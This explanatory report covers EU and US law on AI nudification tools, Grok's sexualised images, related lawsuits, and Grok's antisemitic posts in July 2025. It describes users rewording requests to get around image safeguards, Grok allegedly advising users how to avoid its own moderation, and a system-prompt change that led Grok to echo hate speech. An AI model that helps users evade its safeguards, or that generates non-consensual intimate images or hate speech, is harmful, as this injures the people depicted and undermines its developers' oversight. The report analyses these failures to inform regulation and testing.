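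Most chatbots and image editors have a purpose other than producing the banned output, so a regulator must show two things about them. The first is that the system's design, training or features make that output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification. A one-off result would not meet this test, and a provider would not be responsible if someone rebuilt the model to produce nudes.

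Second, the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These must reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that the provider observes or hears about. A company with good filters at launch could therefore still break the law if it later ignored reports that people were getting round them.

### What makes safeguards adequate

Recital 12 lists measures a provider could take. Some come before release, such as removing harmful images from the training data and training the model to refuse. Others apply after release, such as filtering requests and finished pictures, limiting use, and detecting abusive accounts. The list also includes a way for people to report illegal pictures and have the provider act on them. None of these measures is compulsory, and a provider could presumably choose a different mix.

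To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned pictures or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The provider must also allow for foreseeable attempts at evasion. The measures therefore do not have to prevent every banned picture, but neither the article nor the recital gives an acceptable failure rate.

If the best available filters still fail fairly often, a provider could meet the requirement to match the state of the art without meeting the requirement to demonstrably solve the problem. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, gives OpenAI and Google as examples of companies that block requests for nude pictures of people, but adds that users can get round those blocks too. The provider would then argue that nobody can reasonably expect more, and a regulator could reply that a company can leave out a feature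 it can't make safe. Recital 12 supports both sides to some degree, since it requires measures to be reasonable for the particular system and also to work.

The word "demonstrably" may matter most in practice. A company can show a regulator how often its safeguards failed if it has tested its editor against likely misuse, but not if it has only written a policy forbidding nudity.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, but they are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they had final guidance. A small company with an image editor can fairly complain about this, but it is a poor excuse for a site whose home page advertises undressing women.

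### An editor that refuses nudity

Suppose a company sells an image editor that refuses every direct request for nudity. A user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks to see her in a bikini, and the editor complies. She did not consent to the image, and the user posts it to humiliate her.

The editor is intended for ordinary photo editing, so the simpler case against its provider fails. The bikini picture is not banned material either, because it exposes no intimate parts, so it doesn't matter whether the editor had safeguards. The company would not break this ban however many such pictures it produced. The colleague might still have a claim under data protection or privacy law, which the regulation leaves intact.

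The result changes if users find they can reword their requests to make the clothes smaller or more transparent until the editor produces a nude. The company should have expected people to try this, and if the method works repeatedly, the output is reproducible. Filtering only the requests would probably not be adequate, because the recital also lists filters on finished pictures.

If a researcher then reported a method that still worked, the company would have to fix it. Recital 12 gives no deadline, so a regulator would have to judge whether, say, three weeks was too long.

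Much of Grok's output resembles the bikini picture in this example. In the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed in February and March, users got Grok to remove clothes less often than to make them more revealing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates counted pictures of people in swimwear, so the estimates don't show how many pictures the ban would cover. The same is true of its estimates for pictures of children, because the directive defines CSAM in terms of sexually explicit conduct and children's sexual organs.

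The ban would clearly cover some of Grok's output. The EU's list includes women's bare breasts, so even the upper-body nudity that Musk has defended would count in a realistic picture of a real woman who had not consented. Offlimits' video of a real man undressing would also count if it exposed him. A provider in xAI's position could therefore comply by reliably blocking nudity and sex scenes, while still letting users depict strangers in underwear.

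### Businesses, private users and open models

The ban is narrower for deployers, who break it only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. An advertising agency may use an image editor with weak safeguards for its ordinary work, and is not liable if the editor once produces a nude by accident. But if an employee deliberately bypasses the safeguards of a well-protected editor to make a nude image of a client, that use breaks the ban.

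Heinz and Batista Cabanas also list users among those the ban affects, though the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate is therefore probably outside the ban, which leaves his case to national criminal law. The German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky told Euronews that lawmakers were "going against the technology itself" because they could not enforce human behaviour.

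Developers of open models can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Köver reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, because this would hinder research and leave the market to a few large companies. Under recital 12, the corrections a provider must make after misuse depend on how it released the system, for example as open source. According to Köver, if someone deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model, the result counts as a new system and that person is responsible for it.

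That allowance helps a developer whose model was reasonably safe at release, but it shouldn't help one whose model undresses people without modification. There seem to be plenty of such models. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a study by AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on the model-sharing site undressed a woman in response to a plain request.

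It is less clear whether publishing a model alone triggers the ban, because the ban covers AI systems and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system. A developer that publishes only a model could argue that it has not put a system on the market, and that the provider is whoever builds a website around the model. In October, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) asked for the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

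### Who enforces it

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For a company as large as xAI, the 7% limit would apply. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies, so a nudification site with a turnover of €5 million would face a fine of at most €350,000. Authorities can also take a system off the EU market, which should worry the operators of such a site more.

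The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. It should therefore be the regulator for Grok, both in the standalone app and on X. This would close the gap that private use of the app may leave in the Digital Services Act case.

However, the Commission can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. For AI built into a very large platform, the Commission is supposed to start with the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. X's published risk reports did not list Grok as a risk, so they would be of little use.

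National authorities are responsible for most other systems, including nudification sites that run on someone else's model. Some are not ready to enforce the ban. In June, Soares (2026) reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* that many still lacked the legal powers to do so. Germany has assigned enforcement to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new posts for AI work. Austria had named no authority by 2 December, according to a press release from the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's AI Office was then five months old.

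The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* confirms that people and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Amsterdam case suggests that a well-prepared organisation might get a faster result in court.

### The first days of the ban

On 2 December the Commission sent information requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they had assessed the risk of spreading nudification apps and what they were doing to stop it. The Commission made these requests, its first step alongside the new ban, under an older law, the Digital Services Act. Its announcement did not mention action against any nudification site.

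The Commission said that app stores are often the main way people reach these apps. But a year earlier, Offlimits had found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores made specifically for creating nudes, while Google's search engine immediately led it to pages that listed and promoted nudification websites. Offlimits looked only for dedicated apps, so it may have missed photo editors that can also undress people. Still, its study suggests that the request to Google Search may be the most useful of the four.

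That same morning, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported on an audit with the researcher Benjamin Shultz. Nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were accessible in both Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down.

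A site can be reachable and still comply if it has adequate safeguards, so the researchers also tested ten sites by uploading a lifelike AI-generated picture of a woman. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six displayed a nude for free. The sites relied mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had consent. An uploader's tick is no evidence that the person in the photograph agreed, so it is hard to see how this could meet the requirement for reliable proof.

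The test had an unavoidable limitation because the woman in the picture did not exist, and the ban on intimate images protects only identifiable people. In theory, a site could accept invented faces and reject real ones, though nothing suggests that these sites did. Mantzarlis proposes giving regulators full access to how sites process uploaded photographs, or legally protecting testers who use real photographs donated for testing.

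The audit shows that the sites did not withdraw voluntarily, despite knowing the date for months. It can't show whether enforcement will work, because the authorities had not had time to act. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that Shultz called the ban "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition" for now. The Green MEPs who commissioned the research had more reason to be impatient because, they say, the Commission had promised to enforce the ban from the first day.

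The audit also found that the sites depend on mainstream companies that regulators could put pressure on, including Google and the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the researchers found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites. An operator outside Europe may ignore a fine from a regulator in Bonn or Vienna, but would find it harder to operate without hosting, search results and advertising.

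### Whether the EU needed a new ban

Some lawyers and campaigners thought Europe already had the laws it needed. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, said authorities could already order a platform such as X to change the feature or switch it off, and that the platform would probably face large fines if it refused. AlgorithmWatch's *Stop nudifying deepfakes* argues that the Digital Services Act already obliges the largest platforms and search engines to limit the spread of nudification tools. On this view, the problem in January was that the Commission had been too timid. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* calls the €120 million fine against X "somewhat hesitant" after such long-running violations.

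The Dutch order supports this argument, because the court relied only on existing law and took only five weeks. The Digital Services Act can also cover degrading pictures without nudity, which the ban does not.

Supporters of the ban replied that the older laws act too late and on the wrong companies. AlgorithmWatch (2026) backed the ban because the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how pictures spread on platforms, not how people make them. Tech Policy Press's *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* calls the Act "a key tool, but not a magic wand". Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped lead the negotiations, said there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law".

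Shultz and colleagues provide the best evidence for this side. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including about one in six of the female members, to deepfake pornography. But the 50 include people whose names appeared only in search results or on pages promoting nudification tools. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. Most of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU, which escape the heaviest duties of the Digital Services Act. The system also relied on victims to find and report the pictures.

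Which side is right depends largely on the product. For Grok's public replies on X, the critics have the better case, because the Commission already had a law that covered both the platform and the pictures, and the new ban covers fewer of those pictures. For small nudification sites and private use of a chatbot, the ban fills a gap, though data protection law could already apply in some cases.

The ban is hardest to enforce against nudification sites. A regulator can summon X's Irish company, but it may not even know who runs a nudification site. Shultz and colleagues therefore want legal duties for hosts, payment companies, app stores and domain registrars, and they want search engines to drop a site once authorities have seized it. They also note that EU law, unlike American and British law, sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove sexual deepfakes. The new ban does not add one,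 so a woman whose picture is already circulating in the EU has no new right to have it taken down quickly.

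## Lawsuits and enforcement in the United States

The United States has no general online safety regulator like Ofcom. State attorneys general have pursued xAI over Grok's sexualised images mainly under consumer protection law, and victims have filed more than a dozen lawsuits. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images on request, but it doesn't require developers to stop their models from generating them. No court appears to have decided whether Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, also protects xAI when its own model generated the image.

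### Attorneys general and consumer protection law

In August 2025, months before the images spread, fifteen organisations asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to investigate Grok's "Spicy" mode. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's “Grok Imagine”* (2025), pointed to possible breaches of laws on intimate images, deceptive business practices and children's privacy. The groups repeated the request on 5 January 2026 in Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), which noted that the tool in the August complaint was a separate app with some obstacles to using real people's photographs.

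California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). Two days later he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He demanded that xAI stop creating or publishing sexually explicit fakes of minors and of adults who had not consented, stop helping anyone else to do so, and confirm within five days what it was doing in response. One of the laws he cited, on deepfake pornography, had taken effect only two weeks earlier (CalMatters, 2026), so it was in force for most of the surge, unlike Britain's offence of creating such images.

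xAI's usual defence is that the user made the picture. Even if that is accepted, the demand about helping others lets California argue that the company facilitated it. But the letter covers explicit material, so it probably does not cover Grok's many pictures of adults in bikinis.

California's cease-and-desist letter is only a demand, and the state would have to sue to enforce it. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) describes Virginia and Oregon as the first states to sue, so California had not done so by late November. The later cases name SpaceX as a defendant because it bought xAI in February 2026.

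| Government | Action in 2026 | Legal basis | What it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Investigation, 14 January; cease-and-desist letter, 16 January | State laws on sexual deepfakes, CSAM and unfair competition | An end to making the images or helping others make them |
| Baltimore | Lawsuit, 24 March | City consumer protection ordinance | Civil penalties and an injunction |
| Virginia | Lawsuit, 23 November | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | An injunction, restitution, return of gains, and up to $2,500 for each wilful violation |
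| Oregon | Lawsuit, 23 November | Oregon Unlawful Trade Practices Act | An injunction, return of gains, and penalties, which the law caps at $25,000 for each wilful violation |

The three lawsuits concern what the companies told the public about Grok. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) names X, SpaceX and two xAI companies as defendants. Baltimore alleges that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, according to Insurance Journal (2026). With this approach, the city has to show that Grok was not what xAI said it was, and can avoid arguing over whether the user or the company made a particular picture.

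Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and that they deliberately concealed the risks. Its investigators found that Grok moderated images inconsistently and advised users on how to avoid triggering the moderation. If Virginia can prove that Grok gave this advice, it will badly damage the company's claim that abusers worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards.

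The companies made several public assurances that a court could compare with Grok's behaviour. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a post of 14 January in which Musk said the adult setting allowed nudity only of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". The company could defend this as a description of what it intended, but that would be harder if it knew at the time that Grok was undressing real people in images.

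A company that loses a case over false assurances can comply by promising less. Oregon has tried to address this weakness by also arguing that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an "unconscionable" trade practice. If that claim succeeds, the court could order changes to Grok as well as to its marketing, though Popular AI points out that the wording of the order would determine how much freedom the engineers have in choosing a fix.

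The size of any penalty depends on how the courts count violations. In Virginia, the maximum for one false assurance would be $2,500 if the judge treated it as one violation, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted it once for each of a million account holders. Oregon has asked its court to count every misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately.

In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says he is acting for the millions of Virginians with X accounts whom the company misled. Restitution for misled consumers may not reach a woman who never joined X but whose photograph someone else uploaded, so she would probably have to sue for herself.

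### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Several states make it a crime to create an AI-generated intimate image, but Ding and colleagues found that these laws don't clearly define who the creator is when a user, an app and a model developer are all involved. Minnesota avoided this problem by regulating the tool. Since 1 August 2026 it has banned apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

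xAI challenged the law as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department supported it. In early September the trial judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law while the case continued, so the state could start fining companies, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) explains. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes the judge's reasons. The legislature had passed the law almost unanimously, nobody disputed the harm, and xAI accepted that the state had an interest in reducing the number of such images. The judge considered a ban on supplying the tools a direct response to that harm.

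But by 2 October a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban on "nudified" photos at xAI's request, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A temporary block does not decide whether a law is constitutional, but Minnesota can't enforce the ban while the block lasts.

The lawsuit is in tension with the company's public position that Grok should refuse explicit images of real people. If its safeguards work, the company faces little risk of penalties in Minnesota. It could reply that no filter is perfect and that a $500,000 fine is too harsh for an occasional failure. That is a fair objection to the size of the fine, but a weaker one to making developers responsible for the tool.

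### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act's ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect in May 2025, and its 48-hour removal requirement for platforms took effect in May 2026. The FTC enforces the removal requirement and can treat a platform's failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

The Act does not require developers to test a model, filter its output or switch off a feature. The removal duty begins when a victim, or someone acting for them, reports a picture that is already online, so it does not apply to a picture that a user makes in the Grok app and never posts. Prosecutors could consider charging xAI over pictures that the @grok account posted, but the crime requires someone to publish an image knowingly. The company would answer that nobody there had seen the pictures before the software posted them.

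A removal deadline also does little against mass production. At the rate Genevieve Oh measured in early January, @grok would post about 320,000 more sexualised images during the 48 hours X has to take one down. Most would not be explicit enough for the Act to cover.

For a victim with one picture online, however, the deadline could make a real difference. The women who reported Grok's pictures in January had no such deadline. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported images to X. X removed nothing in three weeks when they reported the images as non-consensual sexual content, but removed them quickly when they made copyright complaints. American law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints, and the audit suggests that X's speed depended more on legal duty than on technical difficulty.

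Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums that people used to generate intimate fakes and found that a new US regulation on such images did not suppress the activity, according to Fontana and colleagues.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hoped the threat of punishment would be enough. It doesn't show that the removal duty has failed, because forums whose members set out to make these images are unlike a mainstream platform that wants to avoid FTC enforcement. Forum users may also be anonymous or live outside the United States. But the finding suggests that the law will have to reach the tools or the companies that supply them, as Minnesota tried to do.

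In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Defiance Act, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports. The bill would give people depicted in sexual deepfakes a federal right to sue.

### Lawsuits by victims

Ashley St. Clair, a political strategist and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January, the day after X announced its restrictions. Grok users had altered a photograph of her fully dressed at 14 to show her in a bikini, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Other pictures showed St. Clair, who is Jewish, as an adult in sexualised positions and in a bikini with swastikas.

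According to The Verge, she argues that Grok is a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed", and she asked for an order to stop xAI making more deepfakes of her. The second argument comes from product liability, the law on defective goods. With it, she can argue that the lack of effective safeguards is a design defect, as inadequate brakes might be in a car, and blame the company for the tool even though other people typed the requests.

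The case quickly moved to federal court, according to *Filed* (2026), from her lawyers at C.A. Goldberg. The same day, xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York because they required her to bring any case in Texas. xAI later asked the Texas court to let its suit continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

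xAI has fought over location in other cases too. In an unrelated privacy suit, a California federal judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not make the clause about Texas reasonably conspicuous, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports. The Texas court doesn't have to follow that decision, and St. Clair may have accepted the terms in some other way. But the ruling should help victims who use Grok. Those who have never used Grok or X have a simpler answer, because they never agreed to any terms.

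On 23 January, a woman suing as Jane Doe filed a proposed class action in California on behalf of herself and others whom Grok had undressed in images. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she accuses xAI of humiliating and sexually exploiting women and girls, and alleges that the company knew the danger and chose to profit from the demand for such images. A judge has since allowed the women in the case to keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The ruling matters because few victims would want their names permanently attached to the pictures. A judge later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

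Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California in March, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into CSAM. The company has a weaker argument in this case that the output was lawful, because the ruling that protects home possession of AI-made pictures of no particular child would not cover such images of real teenagers.

Another proposed class action concerns how xAI trains Grok. The plaintiff, a survivor of child sexual abuse, alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abuse images and then trains it on them so that it can produce more, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If this is true, blaming users would be a poor defence, because they don't choose xAI's training data. This allegation is also the hardest to prove, because the plaintiff would need xAI's records of what it kept and how it filtered that material.

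xAI continues to blame users, and by November it was suing at least two people in the United States for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM, Claims Journal reports. Winning those cases would not clear xAI. A court could find that a user broke the law and that the company also gave them an unsafe tool.

### Whether Section 230 covers generated images

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", such as a user who writes a post. A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, but it can defeat a victim's lawsuit at an early stage.

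If someone makes a fake nude with another tool and posts it on X, Section 230 usually protects X. It is less clear whether Section 230 protects X when Grok generates the picture. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies the Tennessee teenagers' case as one that could test this.

xAI's best argument is that Grok is a neutral tool. It does nothing until a user chooses a photograph and describes the change, and the same feature can put a hat on a dog. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from an American law firm, argues that Section 230 can extend to generative AI because courts have protected automated features that treat all content alike. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), expected judges to keep stretching the protection as far as possible, given the policy behind the law.

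The analogy with earlier technology is weaker than it looks. Crowell relies partly on a 2023 Supreme Court case about Twitter's recommendations of terrorist content, but the court decided that case under the law on aiding terrorism and did not rule on Section 230. Twitter's algorithm was also recommending videos and posts that users had made, whereas Grok generates new content. Crowell itself accepts in a follow-up article that a company can lose its protection as a neutral publisher if it becomes too involved in the output.

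St. Clair's lawyers counter that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." When a user supplies a photograph of a clothed woman, the model generates the naked body that makes the picture harmful, so the harmful part did not come from "another" content provider. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not cover a chatbot's output. His view carries some weight, but courts interpret the text of a law and don't have to follow its author.

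Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites a point from the law professor Eugene Volokh against a defense developers might raise, that a model only rearranges what it learned from other people's work. Human speech also rearranges words that people have heard before, and nobody thinks this excuses a person who writes something defamatory.

The closest ruling so far is in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors said that scammers had used Meta's AI tool to write and illustrate Facebook advertisements for a fraudulent share scheme. In March 2026 a California federal judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' "inspiration", but said "that language is still the creation of Meta".

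On the same day, the judge dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Section 230 protected Meta there because the scammers alone had made the content. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the two decisions and suggests that Section 230 may not cover new material that a model generates.

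Under this reasoning, a victim's claim that xAI's Grok model made the picture could go ahead, while a claim that X's feed recommended it to thousands of people might fail. xAI could try to distinguish *Bouck* by arguing that its users specified the illegal element, whereas Meta's tool allegedly added false statements of its own. That argument would be stronger if Grok did exactly what a user asked than if it added sexual detail, as Jess Asato alleges in London.

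*Bouck* is a limited precedent. One trial judge issued the ruling at an early stage, when he had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and the investors lost in June. Their argument that Meta had helped create the false statements turned their claim into one about securities fraud, which federal law did not let them bring in that form. Victims of Grok would not face that problem, but they would still have to prove a wrong under state or federal law after getting past Section 230.

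Other courts seem to be moving in the same direction. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts' growing reluctance to dismiss generative AI cases under Section 230 before hearing evidence. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill clarifying that AI companies have no immunity for their systems' output, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, leaving the question to the courts.

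In August, the federal appeals court for California and other western states made these early decisions more important. It held, in a case that California brought against Meta, that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services of every size will now have to fight long and expensive cases before they can get them dismissed. This is a serious concern for a small forum that only hosts other people's posts. If xAI loses on Section 230 in the California suits, it could have to hand over internal documents before any appeal, perhaps including records of how it tested Grok.

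The California case also shows that Section 230 can be an issue when a state sues. Virginia and Oregon have reduced that risk by focusing on the companies' own statements.

### App stores and other intermediaries

American officials have also pressed the companies that help people find and pay for undressing tools. The National Association of Attorneys General has written to search engines and payment processors. Ding and colleagues include app stores among the services that support these tools, because people use them to discover and install the tools.

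Apple and Google can therefore act against Grok without waiting for a court. Removing its app from their stores would stop most new installations on phones, and the threat of removal might persuade xAI to change the image editor. But Grok would still work on its website and through the @grok account on X. To cut off that account on phones, Apple and Google would also have to remove the X app, which people use mostly for lawful purposes, and users could still open X in a browser.

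People have used Google's Gemini to edit pictures of women to show them in bikinis, so a rule strict enough to exclude Grok from Google's app store for such pictures could also apply to Gemini. A rule limited to nudity and explicit sex would be easier to apply consistently, but it would not cover many of the images that caused the outcry in January.

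## Antisemitic text and Holocaust denial from Grok

Text generated by Grok has also broken national laws. In July 2025, after xAI changed Grok's instructions, the model posted praise of Adolf Hitler and insults about politicians in Poland and Turkey. A Turkish court blocked some of the posts, and Poland complained to the European Commission. That November, Grok posted Holocaust denial in French. Prosecutors in Paris added the post, and later the sexualised images, to a criminal investigation of X. They have also asked judges to place Elon Musk under formal investigation. American law would protect much of this text, but not the worst of the images.

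### The July 2025 posts and xAI's explanation

Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" before xAI rewrote its system prompt over the 4 July weekend. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), the new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

On 8 July the @grok account wrote that people with Jewish surnames "keep popping up" in extreme left-wing activism. It named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". In a post in Polish, it used a string of obscenities and called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor who had sold the country to Germany. That post had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared, according to Notes from Poland. Some users had provoked Grok, including one who asked for an account of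 Tusk's marriage in the style of a gangster film, but Grok made some of the Nazi references without being provoked.

xAI deleted posts and restricted Grok to replying with images, as Polskie Radio reported, then paused its replies altogether that evening. The company said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He also released the next model, Grok 4, that day, as planned, two days before xAI published its full explanation.

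Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made a code update that accidentally restored old instructions to the @grok account, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. Engineers then removed parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. They blamed lines that told Grok to be blunt even if it offended people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hate speech from earlier in a thread and to put engaging the user ahead of its core values. xAI apologised, removed the old code and published the new system prompt on GitHub.

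This explanation is much more specific than anything X told the Asian governments about Grok's images, but it is incomplete. *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* (Stieffatre) reports that Grok was already claiming over the weekend that Jews secretly control the media, so an update on Monday night can't have caused that. The new "politically incorrect" instruction is a likelier cause. Musk gave another account on 12 July, in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), saying he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. If so, better instructions could only partly fix it.

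### How a changed instruction bypasses earlier tests

A developer tests a model with a particular system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every reply. If one sentence of that prompt changes, the earlier test results may no longer hold, even though the model itself is the same. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. Developers can therefore fix a live product conveniently by changing its prompt, but they can also easily introduce new faults.

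The New York Times measured the effect of xAI's changes by asking Grok questions under different versions of its instructions. The Decoder reports that by 11 July the changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion.

xAI already knew that instructions could cause trouble. In February 2025 an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and promised that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review.

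A reviewer reads only the new lines. An instruction to sound human and keep replies engaging looks harmless, and most reviewers would probably approve it. The old instructions also entered Grok through a code update, so someone who checked only the current system prompt might never have seen them.

To catch the July fault, xAI would have had to test the complete text that the model received, including whatever the code added. The tests needed whole threads rather than single questions, because Grok was picking up hatred from other people's posts. Some threads needed to include extremist posts, and each thread had to be run several times under both the old and the new instructions. Given what Grok wrote in Polish and Turkish, the tests also needed to cover languages other than English. xAI could then have released the update to a small share of users and watched the replies before extending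 it to everyone.

It is unclear whether xAI did any of this. Its engineers found the offending lines within four days, so they could have run similar experiments beforehand.

Full testing of every edit could delay urgent repairs. Days after the apology, Grok 4 was answering questions about its surname by searching the web, where it found the "MechaHitler" joke. The programmer Simon Willison records that xAI quickly changed the instructions again. Waiting weeks for full testing would have left that fault online. In such cases, a developer can often go back to the last instructions it tested, or run a short set of tests on the repair. The surname fault also shows why one round of testing isn't enough for a chatbot that searches the web, since what it finds can change while the model and its instructions stay the same.

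### The Turkish order and the Polish complaint

On 9 July a criminal court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported that prosecutors opened an investigation based on about 50 posts, and that such insults carry up to four years in prison. A minister said Turkey would block Grok completely if necessary. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) found that people in Turkey could still use Grok.

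Critics say the Turkish authorities often use the law on insults to stifle dissent, while the government says it protects the dignity of the president's office. The case complicates Musk's later statement that Grok obeys the law of each country, because in Turkey the chatbot would have to restrict its output under a law that shields the president from ridicule.

On the same day, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission in a letter to investigate X under the Digital Services Act. He argued that the harm had come about "by design", because xAI had told Grok to be politically incorrect. xAI later described what happened as an accident, but someone had also written the old instructions, and the new ones added that weekend were deliberate.

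Arguing about design also fit the Act's requirement to assess risks. Gawkowski would have found it harder to show that each insult to Tusk was illegal. Poland's main opposition party regularly accuses Tusk of serving German interests, though in less crude language. The Commission said it was taking the matter "very seriously" and sent X questions in September, but it opened its case on Grok only after the sexualised images appeared.

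### Holocaust denial in French

On 17 November 2025, Grok replied under a post about a French neo-Nazi, according to The JC (2025). It claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau existed for disinfection against typhus, not for mass executions. Nazi Germany murdered more than a million people at the camp. Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that Grok's reply was still online two days later and had a million views. Grok later wrote that the claim was false and that the reply was gone.

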